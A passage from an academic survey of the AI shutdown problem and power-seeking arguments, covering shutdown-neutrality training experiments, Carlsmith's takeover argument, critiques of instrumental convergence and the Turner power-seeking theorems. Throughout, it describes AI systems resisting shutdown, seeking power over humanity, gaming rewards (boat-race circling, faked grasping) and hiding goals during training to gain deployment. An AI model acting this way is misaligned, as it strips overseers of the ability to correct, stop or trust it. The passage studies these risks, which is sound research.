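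The more important test used 500 questions about lotteries, although the training questions had included no lotteries. In one question, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance that the model will shut down early, in which case the speech scores 4, and a 40% chance that it will shut down late, in which case the speech scores 9. The model can spend effort to change these chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Spending the effort raises the average score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse because the speech scores a point lower whether shutdown comes early or late.

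| Model | Average probability of paying | Questions where paying was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after training | 0.23 | 0% |

This is the best evidence so far for the step from POST to neutrality. If training had only made the models more random, their probability of paying should have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen's fell well below 0.5, and Llama's, already below 0.5, fell further. But neutrality means never paying, and a model that paid 30% of the time would almost certainly pay at least once in ten opportunities. Also, a model that likes even odds would answer the speech question the same way as a neutral one, since 30% and 70% are further from even than 60% and 40%.

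Llama's results on the control questions were less encouraging. When paying would have improved the score for every length of run, a neutral model should have paid. Qwen tended to, but not Llama, which was still reluctant and may have learned to leave shutdown times alone rather than to be neutral about them. That might be no worse for safety. The newer experiments compared each trained model only with its untrained version, so fine-tuning in general might explain some of the change.

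All these systems were small, and the language models only picked answers from a list. None was an agent with a real opportunity to resist shutdown and much to gain by resisting. Cullen and colleagues plan to test more capable agents on more realistic computer tasks. *ShutdownMod* (2026), an October preprint, describes a way to turn records of agents' past actions into shutdown tests.

Neutrality also has to be easier to instil than good goals, or it can't serve as a backstop when the goals go wrong. Thornley thinks it is, because the condition is simple and developers can easily observe how long an agent runs. "Manipulating the button", by contrast, is hard to define. Nobody has yet compared how well training for neutrality and training for good goals carry over to new situations.

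### The cost of ignoring how long you run

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. In his example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. The agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 on average, yet it still gets a perfect usefulness score. If the long game had 101 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 101 and the neutral agent 51 on average.

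Thorstad says the loss can grow without limit. The number of coins lost can, but with two lengths to choose from, the neutral agent never loses more than half of the coins it could have had. The proportion could be higher with more lengths.

He compares the neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes on the grounds that you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you would be richer if you hadn't paid. This argument doesn't account for the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. The neutral agent likewise does its best for each possible length of run and ignores its ability to change the length.

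Thornley can accept the comparison, since ignoring that fact is the purpose of the design. He would reply that ignoring it does less harm than the example suggests. POST makes an agent choose at random only when it can pick for certain how long it will run. When that length is uncertain, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ treats the probabilities as given and still plans for the future. Suppose it can find 50 facts today and none tomorrow, or none today and 101 tomorrow, and believes there is a 90% chance that it will still be running tomorrow. Waiting gives it 0.9 × 101 = 90.9 facts on average, so it waits. But it won't give up even one fact to raise the 90%. In Thornley's Third Theorem, any agent patient enough to wait is also willing to make sacrifices to avoid shutdown, whereas an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would wait without making them.

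People can also choose the length of a run themselves, so the agent doesn't have to arrange a longer one when a task needs it. A developer could use DReST only in training environments where the agent can affect the length, and train the agent as usual elsewhere.

Neutrality still makes an AI somewhat less useful when prolonging the run is part of its job. A delivery robot has to stop and recharge, which delays its parcels. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to recharge. The designers could count only a deliberate command as shutdown. A robot with a flat battery would then still be in its run but delivering nothing, so it would have a reason to recharge before that happened. But the designers would have to make sure the robot had learned the distinction.

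Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured neutral agents' performance by total coins, so we don't know how much performance these agents would lose in realistic work. More broadly, Thorstad argues that this loss is worth accepting only if agents are likely to resist shutdown in dangerous situations, and he thinks nobody has shown that they are.

### Two rival designs

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson take a different approach in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They would give the agent the final goal of being shut down and have it do useful work as a means to that goal. For example, people might promise to switch it off once it has finished a task. This approach is attractive because such an agent would switch itself off if it escaped human control.

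Thornley and colleagues object that an agent that seeks shutdown might behave badly so that people shut it down, a risk that Soares and colleagues had already identified in agents that value shutdown too highly. It might also do serious harm while trying to make sure that nobody could ever turn it on again. A neutral agent has neither motive, because it won't give anything up to shorten or lengthen its run.

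The other design keeps the agent's preferences about shutdown complete but makes some differences in utility infinitely large. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025 preprint) starts from a robot that adds the value of shutting down to the value of its task. If the value of shutting down is the same whatever its user says, the robot might switch itself off when she wants it to carry on, or carry on when she tells it to stop. So the value has to depend on her instruction. A finite value isn't enough, because a sufficiently important task could outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the robot compare its options on obedience first and consider the task only when choosing between equally obedient options.

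Such preferences violate continuity, the one axiom for which, according to Bales, nobody has found a money pump. But if the robot is never quite sure that it has heard an instruction correctly, giving obedience absolute priority means that any further check that makes disobedience slightly less likely matters more than the whole task. It could go on checking its microphone indefinitely, as Bostrom's AI kept counting its 32 paperclips. Thornley's agent avoids this because it doesn't give anything up to influence its own shutdown.

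Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that a preference that changes with the instruction is hard to learn from human preference data. The incomplete preferences in their title are the human's. They want people giving feedback to be able to say that they can't compare two answers, because someone forced to choose will sometimes reverse the choice and look irrational to the robot.

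## How strong must instrumental convergence be to make AI dangerous?

How much AI needs safeguards like Thornley's depends on whether it would otherwise seek power in dangerous ways. Carlsmith made one of the most detailed cases that it might, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A later version appeared in 2025 as a chapter in an Oxford University Press book, *Essays on Longtermism*. The argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

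1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
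4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

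Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with nearly any goal, an AI with a flawed goal will probably seek it, and designers will struggle to find a useful goal that doesn't lead an AI to seek power. Carlsmith's version of the thesis is narrower than Bostrom's. It covers only AI systems that plan strategically in pursuit of flawed objectives, and it predicts that these systems will, by default, seek power that nobody meant them to have.

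Carlsmith calls this an empirical claim and allows for exceptions. An AI that runs an electricity grid might, during certain storms, supply only one of the two towns it is meant to serve. That could do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future unless the AI also does something like hacking into more computers or resisting removal. Training will presumably punish any power-seeking that people notice, so it might produce planners that never consider such plans. He doubts this would be easy, because the AI would have to keep overlooking useful options that it understands well.

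### Wanting power and taking it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, another June preprint, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger thesis than its supporters usually defend. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
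- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Goal Realization concerns goals one at a time, but an agent usually has several, and something that helps with one may damage another.

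Goal Pursuit, in turn, doesn't imply Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Like most people, Thorstad wants his monthly salary, but few people would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Most people would fail if they tried, but most also find the idea unappealing.

An AI can have reason to acquire more resources without having reason to disempower humanity. Suppose an AI that proves theorems values each new theorem at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000. More computers would help it, and it will rent them when they are cheap. But it will disempower humanity to seize the world's computers only if it expects to prove more than 1,000 extra theorems as a result.

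Carlsmith had already considered the objection that people aren't especially hungry for power. He answered that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort isn't worth it, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A very capable AI might find many more easy ways to gain power. He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the agents only for hiding or for finding the hiders, but they learned to grab movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

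These examples support Goal Pursuit in cases where taking resources is easy and the agent has no reason not to. The cheque hurts nobody, and the hide-and-seek players had nothing else to care about. In Thorstad's bank robbery example, the agent also runs no risk of being caught, but his scruples are enough to stop him. Carlsmith accepts that ethics restrains people, so the disagreement is about whether AI systems will have anything similar.

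But Thorstad may be asking Carlsmith to prove too much. Premise 4 is only that some deployed systems will seek power, and a few very capable ones might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith therefore doesn't have to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power, though he does need a reason to expect that people will build and deploy some systems that care very little about what happens to humanity.

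### What does it mean to promote a goal?

Thorstad doesn't dispute that power would help with many goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies*), Nathaniel Sharadin asks whether this is true of the extreme amounts of power that would make an AI dangerous. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's conclusion that nearly any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources therefore requires that acquiring them promotes nearly any goal. Sharadin thinks the stakes are too high to accept this on intuition, without an account of what promoting a goal is.

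One account says that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but then one has to say more likely than what. Sharadin's example is Artie, an academic who wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that he will publish regularly, which gives him a 95% chance of tenure. There is a 10% chance that he will publish sporadically, with a 75% chance of tenure, and a 2% chance that he will publish nothing, with a 0.1% chance. Before he decides, his overall chance of tenure is

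0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911.

If an action promotes a goal only when it raises the goal's probability above its earlier level, then publishing sporadically doesn't promote Artie's goal and even sets it back, because the probability falls from 0.911 to 0.75. That can't be right, since publishing a little is far better for him than publishing nothing.

Sharadin's solution, which he developed with a co-author in 2019, is to compare actions with one another. Doing X rather than Y promotes a goal G if and only if

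Pr(G | X) > Pr(G | Y).

Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with not publishing at all, but not compared with publishing regularly. Bostrom therefore has to specify what he is comparing with acquiring extreme resources. If the alternative is acquiring nothing, his claim is plausible for nearly any goal, but the agent is dangerous only if those are its only two options. Sharadin compares this to saying that, almost whatever Brett wants, he will do better by eating people than by eating poison. This is no reason to fear Brett unless he has nothing else to eat. People could prevent such a forced choice by guaranteeing every AI a modest income.

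If the alternative were acquiring moderate resources, the conclusion would be alarming, but Sharadin thinks the claim is false. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

The gum example depends on the words "right now". An AI that wanted gum at some point would be very slightly more likely to get it with a million dollars, because it could pay for a trip to another town if all the local shops had closed. Under the formula, any increase counts, however small, so acquiring the million would promote the AI's goal if doing so carried no risk, but the reason to acquire it would be tiny. Sharadin thinks dangerous instrumental reasons are probably very weak, if they exist. An agent that cared only about gum might still act on such a reason, but one that also cared about the people it would be taking the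 money from probably wouldn't.

On the rival account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world better match what the goal describes. If Sia's goal is to count all the grains of sand on a beach, each grain she counts brings the world closer to it. Acquiring a fortune doesn't, because she has counted no more sand. Similarly, if a person with a million dollars wants to buy gum, getting another dollar brings the world no closer to one in which they buy it. Sharadin says that on this account, extreme resources promote a goal only if the goal itself involves them.

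But this account seems to rule out too many reasons. Sia doesn't count any sand by buying a lamp to work at night either, yet she plainly has a reason to buy one. If we include the sand she later counts by lamplight, buying the lamp promotes her goal, but then acquiring a fortune to spend on counting machines might promote it too. Sharadin notes that defenders of this account usually combine it with probability, which brings back the question of what to compare an action with. The account therefore does little to weaken instrumental convergence unless it also denies that agents have reasons for ordinary preparation.

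Sharadin's argument is strongest against the idea that one can predict danger without knowing anything about an AI's goals. Bostrom's favourite examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, for which there is always more to do. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are like this. He adds that pursuing extreme resources can be riskier than pursuing moderate ones, even for an agent that would benefit from them. This second reply weakens as AI becomes more capable, because a more capable AI is less likely to fail. Answering the first requires evidence about which goals AI systems will actually have, not just reasoning about resources.

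### Why an AI might end up with dangerous goals

The argument from misalignment is meant to supply that evidence. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (*AI & Society*, 2024), Dung argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and that incentives and poor coordination will lead somebody to build it. Because alignment is hard and many groups might build powerful systems, some of these will be misaligned. Disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so the misaligned systems will try to do it, and by assumption they will be able to. Carlsmith's argument is similar, but he only assigns the outcome a probability, whereas Dung concludes that it will happen.

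Supporters of the argument point to three difficulties, though they stress them to different degrees. One is that developers may reward the wrong thing. Carlsmith describes an AI that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race and learned to keep circling the same blocks instead of finishing. Another, trained on people's ratings, learned to move a robot hand so that it only looked as if it was grasping an object. Such problems are easy to fix in simple systems. But people want advanced AI partly because it finds solutions they wouldn't think of, which makes it hard to foresee how it will satisfy a reward without doing what they wanted.

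Training with a perfect reward can still give an AI the wrong goal. Suppose developers train an AI to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI may learn to look for green arrows instead, and the mistake won't show until the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith compares this to evolution. People were selected for passing on their genes, but they evolved desires for things like sex and status, which they now pursue even while using birth control.

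Wrong goals can also be hard to detect. Ngo and Bales, in a chapter Thorstad discusses, note that advanced systems are difficult to interpret and may have reasons to hide their goals. An AI that understands its situation may behave well in training because good behaviour leads to deployment, where it can do more to achieve its real goal. In that case, instrumental convergence makes misalignment harder to detect as well as more dangerous.

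All of this makes some misalignment likely, but Thorstad objects that some misalignment isn't enough to make AI dangerous. Ngo and Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, so an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone. To do that, an AI would have to count human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or value something else so much that the achievable gains outweighed it. The theorem-proving AI would be dangerous if it valued disempowerment at −10 instead of −1,000, or if taking over would let it prove a million more theorems. Thorstad says supporters of the argument haven't shown that errors in training would be this large.

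### Would an AI that understands people still misbehave?

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is the behaviour of language models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal in this way, because they understand morality fairly well. Thorstad tried Russell's example on OpenAI's GPT-4o, telling it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to infect anyone and said its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering.

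Thorstad makes a similar point about goals that generalise badly. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. GPT-4o could explain why that would be a mistake. Many examples of this kind come from very simple systems, and he expects such errors to become rarer as AI learns from a wider range of situations.

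Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. He expects that an AI able to grasp ideas like "helpful" or "what people want" would be somewhat easier to align. But any very capable AI will need to understand people, whatever its goals are, so the main difficulty is making it care about what people want for its own sake. His example is sophisticated agents trained to get bananas in an environment where they must deal with people. They might learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour, and behave well whenever people rewarded them with bananas, while still wanting only bananas.

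Defenders can add that understanding people well would also help an AI deceive them. Thorstad notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to reveal its plan, so a reassuring answer is weak evidence about what a superintelligent system would do. It is better evidence about GPT-4o, which had little to gain by lying.

The objection weakens arguments that rely on an AI taking its instructions too literally, as in Russell's story, but reward errors and misgeneralised goals don't require the AI to misunderstand anything. Carlsmith's examples, however, don't show that a system trained on a vast range of human writing will care as little about people as his agents care about anything but bananas. He allows that the agents that do best in training might be the ones that care about the right thing. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for Dung, who concludes that disempowerment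 will happen, than for Carlsmith, who needs only a real chance of it.

### What would humanity lose?

"Disempowerment" can also mean several things. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a paper accepted by *The Philosophical Quarterly*, distinguishes three:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example by getting food and shelter or forming relationships.
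- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

An AI might become rich, hire people and use their work for its own purposes. That could be domination, but the workers' daily lives might be no worse, and might even improve. Carlsmith's argument depends on something closer to permanent disenfranchisement of nearly everyone.

Bales points out that instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, not power over other people. One agent can gain the power to do things without taking any from others. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and also helps other people do more. So even an AI that gains enormous power in this sense doesn't have to disempower anyone.

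An AI might still seek power over people so that it could use their labour, or stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Bales notes that these reasons apply most clearly to AI of intermediate ability. A weak system couldn't control people, while one far more capable than humans might have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Force also isn't always the best way to get what one wants from others. Countries often trade instead of fighting because war is costly and its outcome uncertain, and an AI facing human resistance and rival AI systems might choose to trade too.

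A very powerful AI could also harm people without seeking to control them, by taking land, energy or minerals that they need or by changing the environment in ways that make it harder for them to live. How far it went would depend largely on its goals. Bales compares two trading systems, one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, and one that only has to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The first could have a reason to shape all of civilisation around its goal, while the second would have little reason to unless taking control were so easy that it was the simplest way to do even a small job. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop goals as broad as the first one's. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

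## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Bostrom and Omohundro argued for the power claim with examples and general reasoning. Since at least 2015, AI researchers have also tried to prove a version of it mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known result and appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Sceptics thought the fear of power-seeking AI came from attributing human instincts to machines. Turner and his co-authors asked whether power-seeking could follow from the structure of an agent's situation alone.

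### Rewards and power

The agent in their model moves between a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, which takes it to another state, either for certain or with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. Later rewards count for less. If the discount rate γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step later and as 0.81 two steps later. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the highest possible discounted total. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent behaviour.

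They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they ask how well the agent could do on average, over many possible reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

V(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every later step adds up to 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1.

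Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, where its reward is 0.5 on average, so its power is 0.5. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in will pick the better one. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so this agent's power is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

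These figures depend on which reward functions are likely. If the agent's reward function were certain to give 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown would be the state with the most power. The theorems therefore compare what happens when the same rewards go to different states, instead of relying on one particular distribution of rewards.

### What "most" means

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a follow-up at the same conference, illustrate the method with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings:

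| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

An agent that cares only about how the game ends should go left in the 2 of 6 cases where death has the highest reward, and right in the other 4. The split is the same for any three different reward values.

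This result also follows without listing all the cases. If an assignment makes death the best ending, swapping death's reward with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each assignment that favours dying therefore yields two that favour staying alive, and the new assignments are all different. The proofs of the theorems use the same kind of swap in much larger environments.

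Turner and colleagues count one move as better than another for "most" reward functions if, for any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour it as favour the other. A tie is enough, so "most" can mean exactly half, although they show that under slightly stronger conditions the relation can't hold in both directions. The count also gives every rearrangement the same weight, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

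### The two theorems

The paper's main example is an agent that can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. Each room has two states, and the agent can't leave a room once it's inside. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either state or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower state, but if it goes to the upper one, it has to return at the next step.

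Every option the agent has on the left has a counterpart on the right, where the agent can also stay in the upper state. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, its power is 0.5 after shutdown, about 0.59 in the lower state on the left and about 0.67 on the right.

The options theorem generalises this. Suppose that swapping the names of some pairs of states matches everything the agent could do after move B with something it could do after move A. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states that follow each move only by making that move now. Then A is optimal for most reward functions, in the sense above, whatever the discount rate. If the agent also can't return to its current state after choosing B, A leads to at least as much power as B for most of them.

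The long-run theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent eventually stays in one state or repeats a loop of states, or, when chance is involved, settles into a stable mix of states. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another set, and no other pattern worth considering shares a state with either. Then for most reward functions, the agent does at least as well by ending up in the first set as in the second.

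It follows that, if there are at least two states where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions favour not ending up in any particular one of them. A robot might pause in a room because it can leave again, but it has to avoid shutdown because it can't leave that state. Turner and colleagues point out that a living Pac-Man can reach thousands of long-run patterns, while a dead one has only the "game over" screen.

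### Loops, chance and other limits

The theorems require an exact match between the two sides, so having more states on one side isn't enough. Suppose an agent can go left and choose between two final states, or go right into a loop of three states that it has to keep going round, where it gets the average of their rewards. If the five rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the left is better in 70% of the possible arrangements. If the 5 is replaced with 100, the right is better in 60% of them. Which side is better in most arrangements therefore depends on the rewards. The theorems don't apply here because no relabelling turns a loop of three states into a single state.

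Chance causes a similar problem. Suppose the left-hand path leads to a house with probability 90% and to a ditch with probability 10%. Each of two right-hand paths leads to its own house with probability 89% and its own ditch with probability 11%. The right offers more choice, but the probabilities don't match, so the theorems don't cover this case either. Turner and colleagues mention irregular chance events as a limitation and hope for later results about options that are "almost similar". They also say the options theorem's conditions are hard to satisfy. The long-run theorem applies to more of the environments that researchers use, but it assumes a completely patient agent. Turner and colleagues leave open how far its prediction about the agent's choices extends to agents that are only nearly that patient.

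Optimal agents also do not always move towards states with more power. In one of their examples, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3. Power measures how well the agent does on average across reward functions, so a few large gains can raise it, whereas the probability that a move is optimal depends only on how often it is best.

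The measure also assumes that the agent knows the best policy. Anyone can buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win. The paper therefore offers a second definition, based on the policies an agent would actually find. Suppose an environment has five final states and the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing about the environment and moves at random has power 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 if it learns how to reach three of the final states, and to 5/6 if it learns how to reach all five.

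These results are about optimal agents that can observe everything relevant in a finite world. Turner and his co-authors caution that few learned policies are optimal, that many real tasks involve hidden information, and that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli removed the optimality assumption. They consider any procedure that picks an outcome based on a setting, such as a reward function or a number. They call the procedure retargetable from A to B if rearranging the setting can change its choice from A to B. If every setting that leads to A has at least *n* rearrangements that lead to B, and these are all different, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A.

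In the Pac-Man case, *n* is 2. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1 is also retargetable, with *n* = 5, although it doesn't maximise anything. A procedure that always lets Pac-Man die isn't retargetable.

This makes the result much more widely applicable and partly answers an objection in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute. He objects that the theorems use simple models of reinforcement learning, which capture only a small part of human thinking, to describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity. The retargeting theorem requires only a way of setting the agent's behaviour and enough settings that lead to each outcome, so the agent doesn't have to think as those models describe.

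But whether most goals favour survival depends on whether the rearranged rewards are for actions or for outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player can begin by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping. A procedure that picks the action with the highest reward will choose something other than "down" under at least four times as many reward settings as it chooses "down". Suppose the player will die unless it goes down. If the rewards are for actions, the player dies under most settings. If they are for final outcomes, going down is best under most settings, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents with goals about actions less worrying, though also less useful.

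Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, an early system for learning to play Atari games, never got out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewarding the agent for things outside that room could not make it leave. A later method, Go-Explore, can explore the whole level, so a reward almost anywhere in it could draw the agent there. If a useful AI must be one that developers can direct toward many different results, the tendency to seek power should get stronger as AI improves. They label this part of their argument as speculation.

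### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and training pushes an agent towards some goals and away from others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, a short preprint from DeepMind. They assume that an agent learns its own reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. They consider only the reward functions for which everything the agent did in training was optimal.

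Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Two goals fit this training, getting the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it saw in training. Some reward functions that fit the training may make shutdown the best choice. If we take one of these and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state to which the agent could keep returning, the new function also fits, because neither state came up in training. But now the agent should carry on, since it can collect the higher reward repeatedly and the shutdown reward only once. If there are *n* such states, there are *n* possible swaps, so the agent avoids shutdown under at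 least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the fitting reward functions. With nine states, that is at least 90%.

The agent has to be patient enough for returning to be worthwhile. If a state is ten moves away and the agent can stay there, the total discounted reward is about 3.9 times the state's reward for one visit when γ is 0.9, but only 0.004 times when γ is 0.5. The swap is certain to work only if this figure is more than 1.

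Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and invite others to relax them. One is that no reward is negative. With negative rewards, an agent may prefer to stop, for example if it receives a small penalty at every step until its task is done. The most doubtful assumption is that training picks at random from the reward functions compatible with it.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the case for catastrophe depends on agents that would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues connect the two only as a conjecture, that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet understand formally if, when or why agents that seek power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

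Thorstad doubts that keeping options open would lead to a takeover. He cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Similarly, in one of Turner's own examples, a robot will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because it can still smash the vase later but can never unsmash it. An agent that values its options may also not value them enough to cause a disaster for their sake. Power in Turner's sense is only the ability to achieve goals, which an agent might want so that it can help people or save whales.

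The theorems do bear on a different step in the argument. If someone objects that people could simply switch off a misbehaving AI, the theorems give a reason to expect it to resist. Thorstad accepts that this step is important, but it applies only if an AI has already started doing something harmful. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* he adds that a catastrophe would itself interfere with many goals, so agents with those goals may have no reason to resist shutdown if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

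An older theorem deals with resources more directly. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions, in which an agent moves resources around to maximise the sum of the regions' utilities. As Thorstad describes the result, the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain it if the resources will do more good elsewhere by the agent's own standards. This is much closer to a takeover, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent doesn't care what happens in some regions. Tarsney notes that the result also relies on particular rules about how regions change and how resources produce more resources.

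### Dreamland

Thorstad argues that the danger would be easy to remove if the theorems were a good guide to it. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The options theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

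For example, if eight dream states replace death in the Pac-Man table, there are ten states, including the cherry and the apple. If each has a different reward, the best state is in Dreamland in 80% of the arrangements of the rewards.

Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then engineers could remove the threat by giving every AI a Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between the dreams and would treat them all much like shutdown. Thorstad sympathises with this second answer. But if eight dreams count as one outcome because the agent doesn't care which it has, little follows from the fact that shutdown is one state and being active is many.

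The theorem's defenders can reply to the first point that, in practice, engineers probably couldn't make Dreamland large enough. It would have to offer at least as many options as the world outside, and an agent that stayed outside might be able to build a Dreamland of its own.

A better reply to the second point is to attach rewards to features instead of individual states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their discussion of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds, so two screens showing the same items get the same reward. Similarly, if the agent's goals were about the outside world, all the dreams would count as one outcome, and the agent would usually stay out of Dreamland.

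This reply preserves the conclusion that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but it depends on an assumption about which features the agent's goals concern. If they concerned the agent's own inner processes, Dreamland might offer the most variety. It is reasonable to expect an AI trained to do useful work to care about features of the outside world, but that expectation comes from knowing about its training, not from the theorem.

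### Do rearranged rewards predict a trained agent's behaviour?

Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do if those values were rearranged doesn't affect its behavior. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each state in the left-hand room at 2 and each state in the right-hand room at 1. It will shut down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would make it go right, and most other rearrangements would also lead it away from shutdown. This is worrying only if slightly different training could easily have given the agent one of those other sets of values.

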